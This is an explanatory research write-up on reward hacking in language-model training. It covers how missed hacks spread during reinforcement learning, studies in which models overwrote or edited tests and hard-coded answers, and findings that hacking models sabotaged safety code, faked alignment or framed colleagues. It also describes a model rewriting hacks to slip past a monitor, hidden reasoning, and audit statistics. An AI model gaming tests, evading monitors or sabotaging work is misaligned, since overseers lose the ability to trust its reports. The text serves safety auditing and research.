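The 2,000 missed hacks in the million-episode audit would do little harm if the model learned nothing from them beyond the prompts on which they occurred. But a model can generalize from hacks in three ways:

- It can use the same exploit on new tasks, for instance by replacing the tests in an environment it has never seen.
- It can use new exploits, for instance by hard-coding expected answers after learning to replace tests.
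- It can misbehave where there is no reward to hack, for instance by deceiving users or working against the people who oversee it.

The most serious kind of generalization is from reward hacking to broader misconduct. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking could lead to deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research. Enough undetected hacking to teach a model one exploit may still be too little to change its general conduct, so each kind of generalization needs its own evidence.

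In supervised training on a fixed log, the share of undetected hacks stays constant, while in reinforcement learning a rewarded exploit becomes more common from batch to batch. Developers often do supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the hacks left in a log can determine how often the model hacks when reinforcement learning begins.

A model can learn to hack even from data that contains no hacks, as GPT-4o-mini did with the hack-free dataset described earlier. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that a model still learned to confuse dates when they dropped a small set of prompts, but not when they had a different model answer those prompts.

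### How fast a rare exploit spreads

Let p be the share of episodes that use the exploit. Suppose that one update makes these episodes a times as likely as before, on average, and all other episodes b times as likely. Then

new p = a × p

new (1 − p) = b × (1 − p)

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the odds of hacking, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of a/b. If this factor is the same at every step, the logarithm of the odds rises by a constant amount k = ln(a/b) per step:

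log-odds after t steps = log-odds at the start + k × t

The exploit reaches half of all episodes when the log-odds reach zero. From a starting share p₀, this takes

t = (1/k) × ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)

The logarithm is 4.6 for an exploit that starts at 1% and 6.9 for one that starts at 0.1%. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes only about 1.5 times as long to reach 50%, and each further tenfold reduction in the starting rate adds another 2.3/k to the time.

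If each step raises the odds of the exploit by 5%, it needs 94 steps from a starting rate of 1% and 142 steps from 0.1%. Suppose a developer filters a log with 90% recall and trains a model on what remains, which cuts the model's starting rate of hacking tenfold. If the environments still allow the exploit, the filtering delays it by only 47 steps.

The derivation is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes a model in training:

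change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an episode shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the update changed the episode's probability. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(a − b).

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. They first demonstrated this in a toy setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common if it tended to accompany good answers and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no answer had could not become more or less common. They then trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for correctness. The equation closely accounted for how the model's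 tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. Habits that accompany a missed hack, such as reasoning at length about the tests, could spread in the same way without being rewarded themselves.

However, the good fit doesn't confirm the growth model, because the Price equation is true by definition. Soubki and colleagues calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each update, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. To forecast a future change, the developer has to assume something about k.

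### When the growth rate isn't constant

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more detailed equation for this kind of training. Leaving out random noise, it is

change in probability = η × probability × f

where η is the step size and f is the episode's fitness, a term that sums the advantages of all the episodes the model might produce. Each counts in proportion to how often the model produces it and how strongly an update on it carries over to the episode in question. In these terms, k is the step size times the difference in fitness between hacks and other episodes.

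This difference may be far from constant. If hacks reinforce mainly each other, a rare exploit gets hardly any reinforcement, because the model seldom uses it. In Wong and colleagues' setup, with 256 episodes per step, an exploit with a share of 0.1% would be absent from about 77% of the steps. Suppose, then, that k is proportional to p. The time to reach 50% is now proportional to

1/p₀ − 2 + ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)

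which is about 103 for a start at 1% and 1,005 for a start at 0.1%. The rarer exploit now takes almost ten times as long. The table compares the two assumptions, with the second adjusted to give the same time from 1%.

| Starting share | Steps to 50% if k is constant | Steps to 50% if k is proportional to p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 9 |
| 1% | 94 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 142 | about 920 |
| 0.01% | 189 | about 9,200 |

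In a 400-step run, the exploit takes over from all four starting points if k is constant, but only from the two highest if k is proportional to p. Whether reducing hacking from 1% to 0.1% before reinforcement learning is worthwhile therefore depends largely on which assumption about k is more accurate.

GRPO probably lies in between. It partly compensates for rarity, since a lone hack among 15 failures gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 when half of the group succeeds. Reinforcing a hack on one prompt can also strengthen similar hacks on others. But k shrinks as the model gets better at solving problems honestly, which can stop an exploit well short of 100%.

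A monitor that penalizes hacks during reinforcement learning lowers k directly. If it misses hacks at random and catches a high enough fraction of them, k becomes negative and the exploit dies out whatever its starting share. An exploit that the monitor systematically misses keeps its full growth rate, as in the experiments by Ward and colleagues.

When a model very rarely uses an exploit at the start of training, chance matters more than either formula. If it uses the exploit once in a million episodes, a run of 102,400 episodes has only about a 10% chance of containing it. At one in 10,000, the model would use it about ten times even if training never made it more common.

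Nobody can read k directly from a training log, but researchers have begun to measure the pressures behind it. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. A developer could use such measurements to learn whether a known exploit grows more slowly when it is rare, and so whether a partial cleanup would delay its regrowth much.

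Other work on these dynamics still relies on toy models. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* covers how the starting point shapes later training, including cases in which common behaviors gain more ground over rare ones. *Physics of RL* examines when training favors reasoning about the reward over behavior that earns reward without it. In its model, more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so if the starting probability falls by some factor, multiplying the diversity by some other factor can offset it. A small residue of missed hacks could therefore be more dangerous in a varied training run than in a single environment, at least if those hacks teach the model to think about its reward.

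### One percent of a training set

*Countdown-Code* provides the best measurements of how a small share of hacks in supervised data affects later reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini attempt about 16,000 Countdown puzzles, each with a solution file and a test file that the model could edit. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to. They kept the 15,599 answers that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these answers, or roughly 190, were hacks.

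They then trained smaller models on these answers and continued with GRPO, using 4,000 new puzzles and rewarding any answer that passed the test. Only two of eight models had learned to hack during reinforcement learning without the supervised stage, but models that had not learned to hack began to do so once the supervised stage was added. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started near zero, peaked at 80% to 90% during training, and exceeded 96% of puzzles in a final evaluation.

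To check whether the hacks in the supervised data caused this effect, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Including about 190 hacked examples was therefore enough to make the model hack almost always.

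*Countdown-Code* tested no nonzero share of hacks smaller than 1.2%, so its results don't establish 1% as a threshold. An audit with 90% recall would have left about 19 hacks in the data, a tenth as many. That might also have been enough, or it might have had no effect, but the paper didn't test it.

Some models also hacked little at 1.2%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked at rates below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues wanted to find out whether small models needed more examples of hacking, so they built datasets of 2,000 answers in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and tested three models with about 3 billion parameters.

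| Model | Hacking after 5% contamination | Hacking after 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80%, but later | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45% to 52% |

Llama behaved as the growth model predicts, with the starting share affecting only how soon the exploit took over. Contrary to the prediction, less contamination also made hacking level off at a lower level in the two Qwen models. This may be because the model has more time to learn to solve the puzzles honestly when the exploit spreads more slowly, which leaves it less to gain by hacking.

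Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks in the training data matters rather than their number. Souly and colleagues (2025), in contrast, found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the dataset. But Khalifa and colleagues' comparison can't separate share from number, because the dataset was fixed at 2,000 answers and both rose together, from 5% (100 hacks) to 10% (200) and 20% (400). A comparison between the two experiments provides better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 100 hacks among 2,000 answers than on about 190 among 15,599, which suggests that the share matters. But the datasets also differed in how much honest work the model could learn from them.

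For a developer with a very large log, it matters whether generalization depends on the share of undetected hacks or their number. In the million-episode audit, the 2,000 missed hacks make up about 0.7% of the successful episodes left after filtering. That is a little over half the share that was enough for hacking to generalize in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but more than ten times the number. If the number matters, the risk grows with the log even when the monitor's recall stays the same.

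The kind of hack in the data mattered too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking during reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. A small amount of hacking left in the data can therefore determine which exploit a model adopts, as well as whether it adopts one.

### From one exploit to others

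To see whether the hacking carried over to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed each model up to three of a problem's tests and kept the rest hidden. They used GPT-5-nano to check whether solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as code with the expected answers copied into it.

| Model | Before training | After both stages |
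|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | near zero | 17% |

The models had learned to hack by tampering with files, but now they hard-coded answers, so the hacking generalized to a new exploit as well as to new tasks. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was still only 3% after supervised training and rose during reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested it between the two stages would have seen little cause for concern.

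These percentages count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so a model that became worse at writing honest code would appear to hack more even if it hard-coded answers no more often. That can't easily explain the whole increase, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain. Penalizing hacks during the Countdown training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, but this required a detector that caught every hack.

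*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a harder test of whether models generalize to new exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked about 25% of the time, but Qwen3-32B did so less than 5% of the time. Both models had evidently learned how to hack, but only GPT-OSS-20B had become much more inclined to do it unasked.

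Every example in this training set was a hack. If Qwen3-32B barely generalizes from such a set, a 1% residue of hacks would be unlikely to make it generalize through supervised training alone. EleutherAI had also tried many setups for teaching Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack by reinforcement learning, but the models learned very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, hacked almost every puzzle after supervised training on contaminated data. The exploits were different, and some of EleutherAI's were much harder to find, but the contrast fits the idea that a few demonstrations can give a model a starting point that it rarely finds through reinforcement learning alone.

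### From reward hacking to broader misconduct

The strongest evidence that reward hacking can change a model's general behavior comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They taught models about certain exploits, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. In unrelated tests, the models that learned to hack cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share their developer's aims, and sabotaged code meant for safety research. Training on the documents alone had not caused this behavior.

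The amount of hacking can't be the only factor, because inoculation prompting greatly reduced the misconduct in both that study and Jose and Stastny's, even though the models kept hacking. A model apparently learns different things from the same hack depending on whether it had permission. In an ordinary run, the model usually doesn't have permission for the hacks that are missed, so they resemble the more harmful case.

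Other researchers have found a weaker effect or none. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and openly available training tasks. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three working exploits. In one setting, they described the exploits in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking.

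Golechha and colleagues used the six misalignment tests from the original study but with a stricter judge, because the original grading had counted confused or meaningless answers from smaller models as misaligned. The table shows the average over all six tests and the result of the test in which a model could frame a colleague, which contributed most in the Olmo models.

| How the model learned about the exploits | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
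|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the other five tests averaged only 2.4%, so the change was large in one situation and small elsewhere. It was also less consistent than in Anthropic's models. Neither GPT-OSS model learned the exploits from documents alone.

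Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the exploits disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning in general. With documents, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its counterpart without exploits. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because the model without exploits had also drifted slightly toward misalignment. The documents caused part of the misalignment, since they raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning.

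Golechha and colleagues also tried six instructions on Olmo 7B, some permitting or requesting the hacks and others forbidding them. The model learned to hack under all six, and misalignment in two of the tests was highest under permissive instructions. This is the opposite of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found, but Golechha and colleagues describe their results as unclear and later found settings that tend to produce more misalignment.

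Larger open models have also become frequent reward hackers without becoming broadly misaligned. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack in varied coding environments, without documents or prompts describing the exploits. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat. Both models also hacked more in some unfamiliar environments, mostly ones that resembled their training. But their scores on the six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training. Supervised training on bad behavior can make both models broadly misaligned, but from the coding environments they may have learned a set of tricks without coming to treat cheating as part of their character.

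A related null result concerns reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care about pleasing whatever scores it rather than about the task. To test for this, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model on synthetic documents describing the preferences of its grader and of another party, such as its users, then measured whose preferences the model adopted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking seen in the original work. The reinforcement learning had no exploits planted in it, so the result is more informative about ordinary training than about hacking.

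Several differences could explain the mixed results. Anthropic's environments are more realistic than the public ones, and its models may behave more consistently across situations, which would spread bad habits as well as good ones. Telling a model about exploits beforehand may encourage it to treat them all as one kind of wrongdoing. Failed attempts to produce the effect are probably published less often, so the published studies may overstate how common it is.

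All of these experiments tested models after they had learned to hack often. Golechha and colleagues, for instance, mostly chose the checkpoint just after hacking peaked. The null results are therefore more informative than the positive ones for a developer who has missed only a few hacks. If a model that hacks at every opportunity otherwise behaves well, a few missed hacks in the same setup are unlikely to cause misalignment. A positive result doesn't show how much hacking would have been enough to cause it. In reinforcement learning, though, a few missed hacks can grow into frequent hacking before the run ends.

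### Varying the undetected share directly

None of these studies measures how broader misconduct depends on the share of hacks left undetected. *Countdown-Code* varied the share of supervised data that was hacked, but it didn't test shares between zero and 1.2% and measured only hacking. Ward and colleagues lowered their monitor's recall in their GRAFT experiments, but their outcome was also hacking.

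An experiment on supervised training could start with a log in which every hack is known. The researchers would make several versions in which hacks make up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the examples. They would repeat this with logs of different sizes to separate the effect of the hacks' share from the effect of their number. A hundred hacks are 0.1% of 100,000 examples and 1% of 10,000, so if the number matters rather than the share, models trained on the two logs should behave alike. To compare random with systematic misses, the researchers would leave a random selection of hacks in some versions and only hacks that use one exploit in others.

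Each model would then go through reinforcement learning twice, once with the exploits repaired and once with them working. The runs with repaired exploits would show what the model had learned from the log alone. The runs with working exploits would show whether a smaller residue prevents hacking or only delays it, and therefore which of the two growth assumptions is more accurate.

In reinforcement learning itself, the undetected share is hard to control because it changes as the model learns. Researchers could hold it constant by using the true labels to remove surplus hacks from each batch. They would do this after calculating the advantages, so that the remaining hacks aren't reinforced more strongly. At a share of 0.1%, a run of 102,400 episodes would reinforce about 100 hacks. Comparing this run with one in which the exploit can spread freely would separate the effect of a small, constant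 share from the effect of its growth. If the model hacks too rarely at first to reach the chosen share, the researchers would have to add prompts on which it already hacks.

They would test each model on new tasks with the same exploit, on tasks with different exploits, and in situations with no visible score. The last group should include both conversation and long coding tasks, because after safety training Anthropic's model seemed aligned in chat but not when programming. Models trained with the exploits disabled would be the comparison.

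The main difficulty would be the number of training runs. Distinguishing a misconduct rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 independent answers per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many answers are easy to generate, but answers from one model only describe that model. Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 7B models with documents, changing only the random seed, and the models framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. With that much variation between runs, each share tested would need many separately trained models.

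## How much sampling and searching an audit needs

Nobody has measured how much undetected hacking is harmless, so a developer at least needs to estimate how much an audit has missed. An audit needs both a random sample of the unflagged episodes and a targeted search. The sample provides that estimate but turns up very few hacks, while the search finds many more but doesn't show how many remain.

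### What a clean sample can rule out

In the million-episode audit, 2,000 of the 972,200 unflagged episodes are hacks, or about 0.2%. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 1,500 unflagged episodes and recognize every hack they see. The chance that they find none is

(1 − 2,000/972,200)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

About one audit in twenty would therefore produce a clean sample with all 2,000 hacks still in the log.

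The same reasoning gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean reviews, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the rate | Hacks that could remain |
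|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,700 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 970 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 97 |

At five minutes per episode, 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, and long agentic episodes take more than five minutes to read.

Most samples of 1,500 episodes would contain a few hacks, three on average. If an audit finds three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.04% to 0.58%, so between 400 and 5,700 hacks could remain. A sample of this size can distinguish hundreds of missed hacks from tens of thousands, but not 1,000 from 3,000.

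### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers, whether people or language models, miss some hacks and wrongly flag some honest episodes. If a reviewer has recall r and false positive rate f, and the true rate of hacks is θ, the reviewer will flag a share of

observed rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists developed this correction for imperfect medical tests. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses a language model as the reviewer to estimate how often users see forbidden content. They point out that false positives matter more than misses when violations are rare.

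Suppose reviewers read 30,000 unflagged episodes from the million-episode audit, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. They would flag about 79 episodes, 49 of them hacks and 30 honest. The uncorrected rate is 0.26%, and the formula corrects it to the true 0.2%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the reviewer's error rates precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a classifier on 164 labeled examples. The classifier recognized 61 of 70 positives and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negatives, a false positive rate of 3.2%. If a reviewer flags a smaller share of episodes than this, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero. A reviewer with these error rates would flag about 3.4% of the unflagged episodes, and about 95% of its flags would be false alarms. With only three errors in 94, the actual false positive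 rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 9%, so the developer couldn't tell from the corrected figure whether 2,000 hacks had been missed or none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when r and f are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

When hacks are rare, having a second person check every flag is simpler. This removes most false alarms, so the developer only has to correct for misses. If reviewers with recall r find no hacks in n episodes, the upper bound on the hack rate becomes 3/(rn). At 80% recall, 1,500 clean reviews rule out rates above 0.25%, compared with 0.2% at perfect recall.

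A count of zero is very weak evidence if nobody has measured the reviewer's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model judge that recognized only about a fifth of known defect patterns in the work of AI agents. On part of the data the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. The same caution applies to developers' published figures on their training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, puts the share of confirmed hacks below 2% throughout reinforcement learning. If the checks behind that figure caught half of all hacks, the true share could have been close to 4%.

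A developer can measure recall by mixing known hacks into the sample without telling the reviewers. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for specialists in legal document review, describes how reviewers may judge differently if they know that every document in front of them has already been rejected. Mixing in known hacks also counters this bias. The measured recall depends on how hard the known hacks are to recognize. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that its training monitor reliably detected, to make them less conspicuous. After one attempt, the monitor still detected all of them often enough to rate them severe. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for that rating.

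### Sampling by environment

The calculations so far assume that reviewers draw episodes at random from the whole log. Picking a few environments and reading many episodes from each is often more convenient, but a clean sample chosen this way can provide almost no evidence that the rest of the log is clean.

Suppose the million episodes come from 2,000 environments with 500 episodes each, and all 2,000 missed hacks come from ten of these environments. Reviewers pick 15 environments at random and read 100 episodes from each. They have again read 1,500 episodes, but the chance that their 15 environments include none of the flawed ones is

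(1 − 10/2,000)¹⁵ ≈ 0.93

The sample would contain no reward hacks 93% of the time, compared with 5% for 1,500 episodes drawn from the whole log. The rule of three must therefore be applied to the number of environments, and finding no hacks in 15 environments rules out only the possibility that more than about 20% of environments are flawed.

Hacks do tend to cluster like this. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested three leading models on 1,860 terminal tasks, instructing them to pass the checks without doing the work. They produced 3,632 hacks, all on 409 of the tasks (22%). Because the models were told to hack, these numbers show which tasks a model can exploit, not how often it would exploit them in training.

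A better plan is to read five episodes from each of the 2,000 environments, or 10,000 in total. If 40% of a flawed environment's unflagged episodes are hacks, as in this example, five reviews have a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). A random sample of 10,000 episodes from the whole log does nearly as well on large environments but much worse on small ones. It has only an 18% chance of including any of the 20 hacks in a 50-episode environment. Small environments matter because the developer wants to find flaws to repair, and a small environment may be used more in the next run.

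This plan overrepresents small environments, so the developer has to weight each result by the number of episodes in its environment before estimating the overall rate. Anthropic used such weights to estimate that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that they were simulated. The rate was higher in certain website and computer tasks, at 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. Reviewers who saw only the overall rate would not have known to look at these tasks.

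The confidence interval should also account for the clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with clustered data by randomly resampling whole papers 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. For a training log, the developer would resample whole environments.

Reviewers can also sample suspicious episodes more often. Dobi and colleagues select content partly by a risk score, but give even low-scoring items some chance of selection. They then weight each selected item by the inverse of that chance, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose the 10% of unflagged episodes with the highest monitor scores contain 1,600 of the 2,000 missed hacks. If reviewers read 750 episodes from that group and 750 from the rest, they find almost 13 hacks on average instead of three. The standard error of the estimated total improves much less, from about 1,140 hacks to 820.

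This method gives less protection against systematic misses, which may have low scores. If the 750 episodes reviewed from the low-scoring group are all clean, that group could still contain up to 3,500 hacks, whereas finding no hacks in 1,500 episodes from the whole log would have limited the total to about 1,900.

### The error that exposed the model's reasoning

A small sample can reveal a common problem. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that earns reward partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable.

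Redwood Research argues that an inspection of 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the error. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 did is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02%. Even 36 inputs would have been enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the problem when it affected the two earlier models, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would catch most such faults before training.

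The argument assumes that the inspector knows the reward code isn't supposed to see the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem. The argument also assumes that the sample comes from the full mix of environments. Anthropic says the error was confined to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments, so an inspector who read only programming episodes would have missed it. Redwood Research concedes that a representative sample may not exist before the first production model has been trained.

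A separate, earlier error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, so 100 random inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing it. But those episodes were concentrated near the end of training. If they all fell in the last hundredth of the run, up to 1% of the episodes there would have been affected. At a rate of 1%, 300 inputs from that stretch would have had about a 95% chance of including an affected episode. Redwood Research suggests focusing part of an audit on especially influential periods such as this one.

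It also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the episodes. A program takes random episodes, changes only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. The program can test every environment, so there is no need to estimate from a sample. Developers could test for some exploits similarly, for instance by replacing a solution with useless code and checking whether it still earns the reward.

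### Estimating the total from two detectors

The overlap between two detectors' findings on the same log gives another estimate of how many hacks both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Let N be the unknown total number of hacks. The first detector finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m hacks appear on both lists. If the detectors work independently, the second finds the same share of the first detector's hacks as of all hacks:

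m / n₁ = n₂ / N

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the million-episode audit, the monitor finds 18,000 hacks. Suppose a second detector with a recall of 60% finds 12,000, of which 10,800 are also on the monitor's list. The estimated total is 18,000 × 12,000 / 10,800 = 20,000, which matches the true number. Together, the detectors have found 19,200 hacks, so 800 remain. Reviewers have to confirm the flags first, because false alarms that appear on only one list would inflate the estimate.

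For small counts, statisticians prefer a less biased version of the capture-recapture estimate, N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses the method's use on computer-checked proofs and describes its history in software inspection. Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one capture. Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, so they could compare the estimates with the true counts.

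The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the same hacks are often easy or hard for both detectors to catch. Suppose half of the 20,000 hacks are easy and half are hard, and each detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Hacks | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
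| Total | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |

The estimate is 12,000 × 12,000 / 9,000 = 16,000 hacks. Together the detectors have found 15,000 different hacks, so the developer would believe that 1,000 remain when the true number is 5,000. The estimate leaves out any exploit that neither detector can recognize, because it adds nothing to any of the three counts.

Using two language models as detectors is risky because they may miss the same hacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one collection of tests. Some apparently unrelated models agreed just as closely, and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Detectors that use different evidence, such as the commands an agent ran and the model's internal activations, may share fewer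 weaknesses, although some hacks could be hard to spot in both.

The safest second detector is a random sample read by careful reviewers. An episode's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how easily the monitor recognizes it, so the assumption holds as long as the reviewers don't overlook the same hacks as the monitor. But random sampling finds few hacks, so the estimate is imprecise.

With three or more detectors, the developer can use an estimate by the statistician Anne Chao. It counts the hacks that exactly one detector found (f₁) and those that exactly two found (f₂), and estimates the number that all of them missed as

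f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If many hacks appear on only one list, many more probably appear on none. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a collection of 2,481 scientific documents, 120 of them relevant. Five classifiers took turns proposing documents for review. The first 500 reviews found 92 relevant documents, 40 of them proposed by only one classifier and 33 by exactly two. Chao's formula then gives 40² / (2 × 33) ≈ 24 missed documents and a total of 116, with a 95% confidence interval from 103 to 145. When some items are harder to find than others, the estimate is only a lower bound, so a developer who treats it as the most likely total will tend to stop too early.

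### Searching the log

Random sampling is very unlikely to find extremely rare behavior. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases like those in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The four incidents it identified involved seven runs. The widest search covered about 481 million transcripts, and a random sample of 30,000 of them would have had about a 0.04% chance of including any of the seven runs.

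The first, smaller search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began on July 23, 2026, and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs. To get through so many transcripts quickly, it used AI agents to search for relevant material. This search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found among them a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

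Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully might not have helped, because the problem was the missing transcripts. An audit of a training log can fail the same way if it leaves out abandoned runs, subagents' logs or environments from outside suppliers. Before searching, the developer should compare the list of files with an independent record, such as the training program's episode count.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

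The recall of a two-stage search is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the first stage passes on 95% of hacks and the second identifies 90% of those, the search finds 85.5%. The first stage should therefore pass on anything that might be a hack, even if most of it is harmless. Finding the known incidents again was a useful check, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Sampling the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would be a more independent test, though even a sample of 30,000 with no relevant transcripts would be consistent with as many as about 47,000 among those set aside.

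The second stage is also difficult, because a hack can be a small part of a long episode. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) built a test set of 169 episodes from AI agents doing research, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with hacks that the researchers had inserted. Half of the episodes were more than a million characters long. A typical episode contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack.

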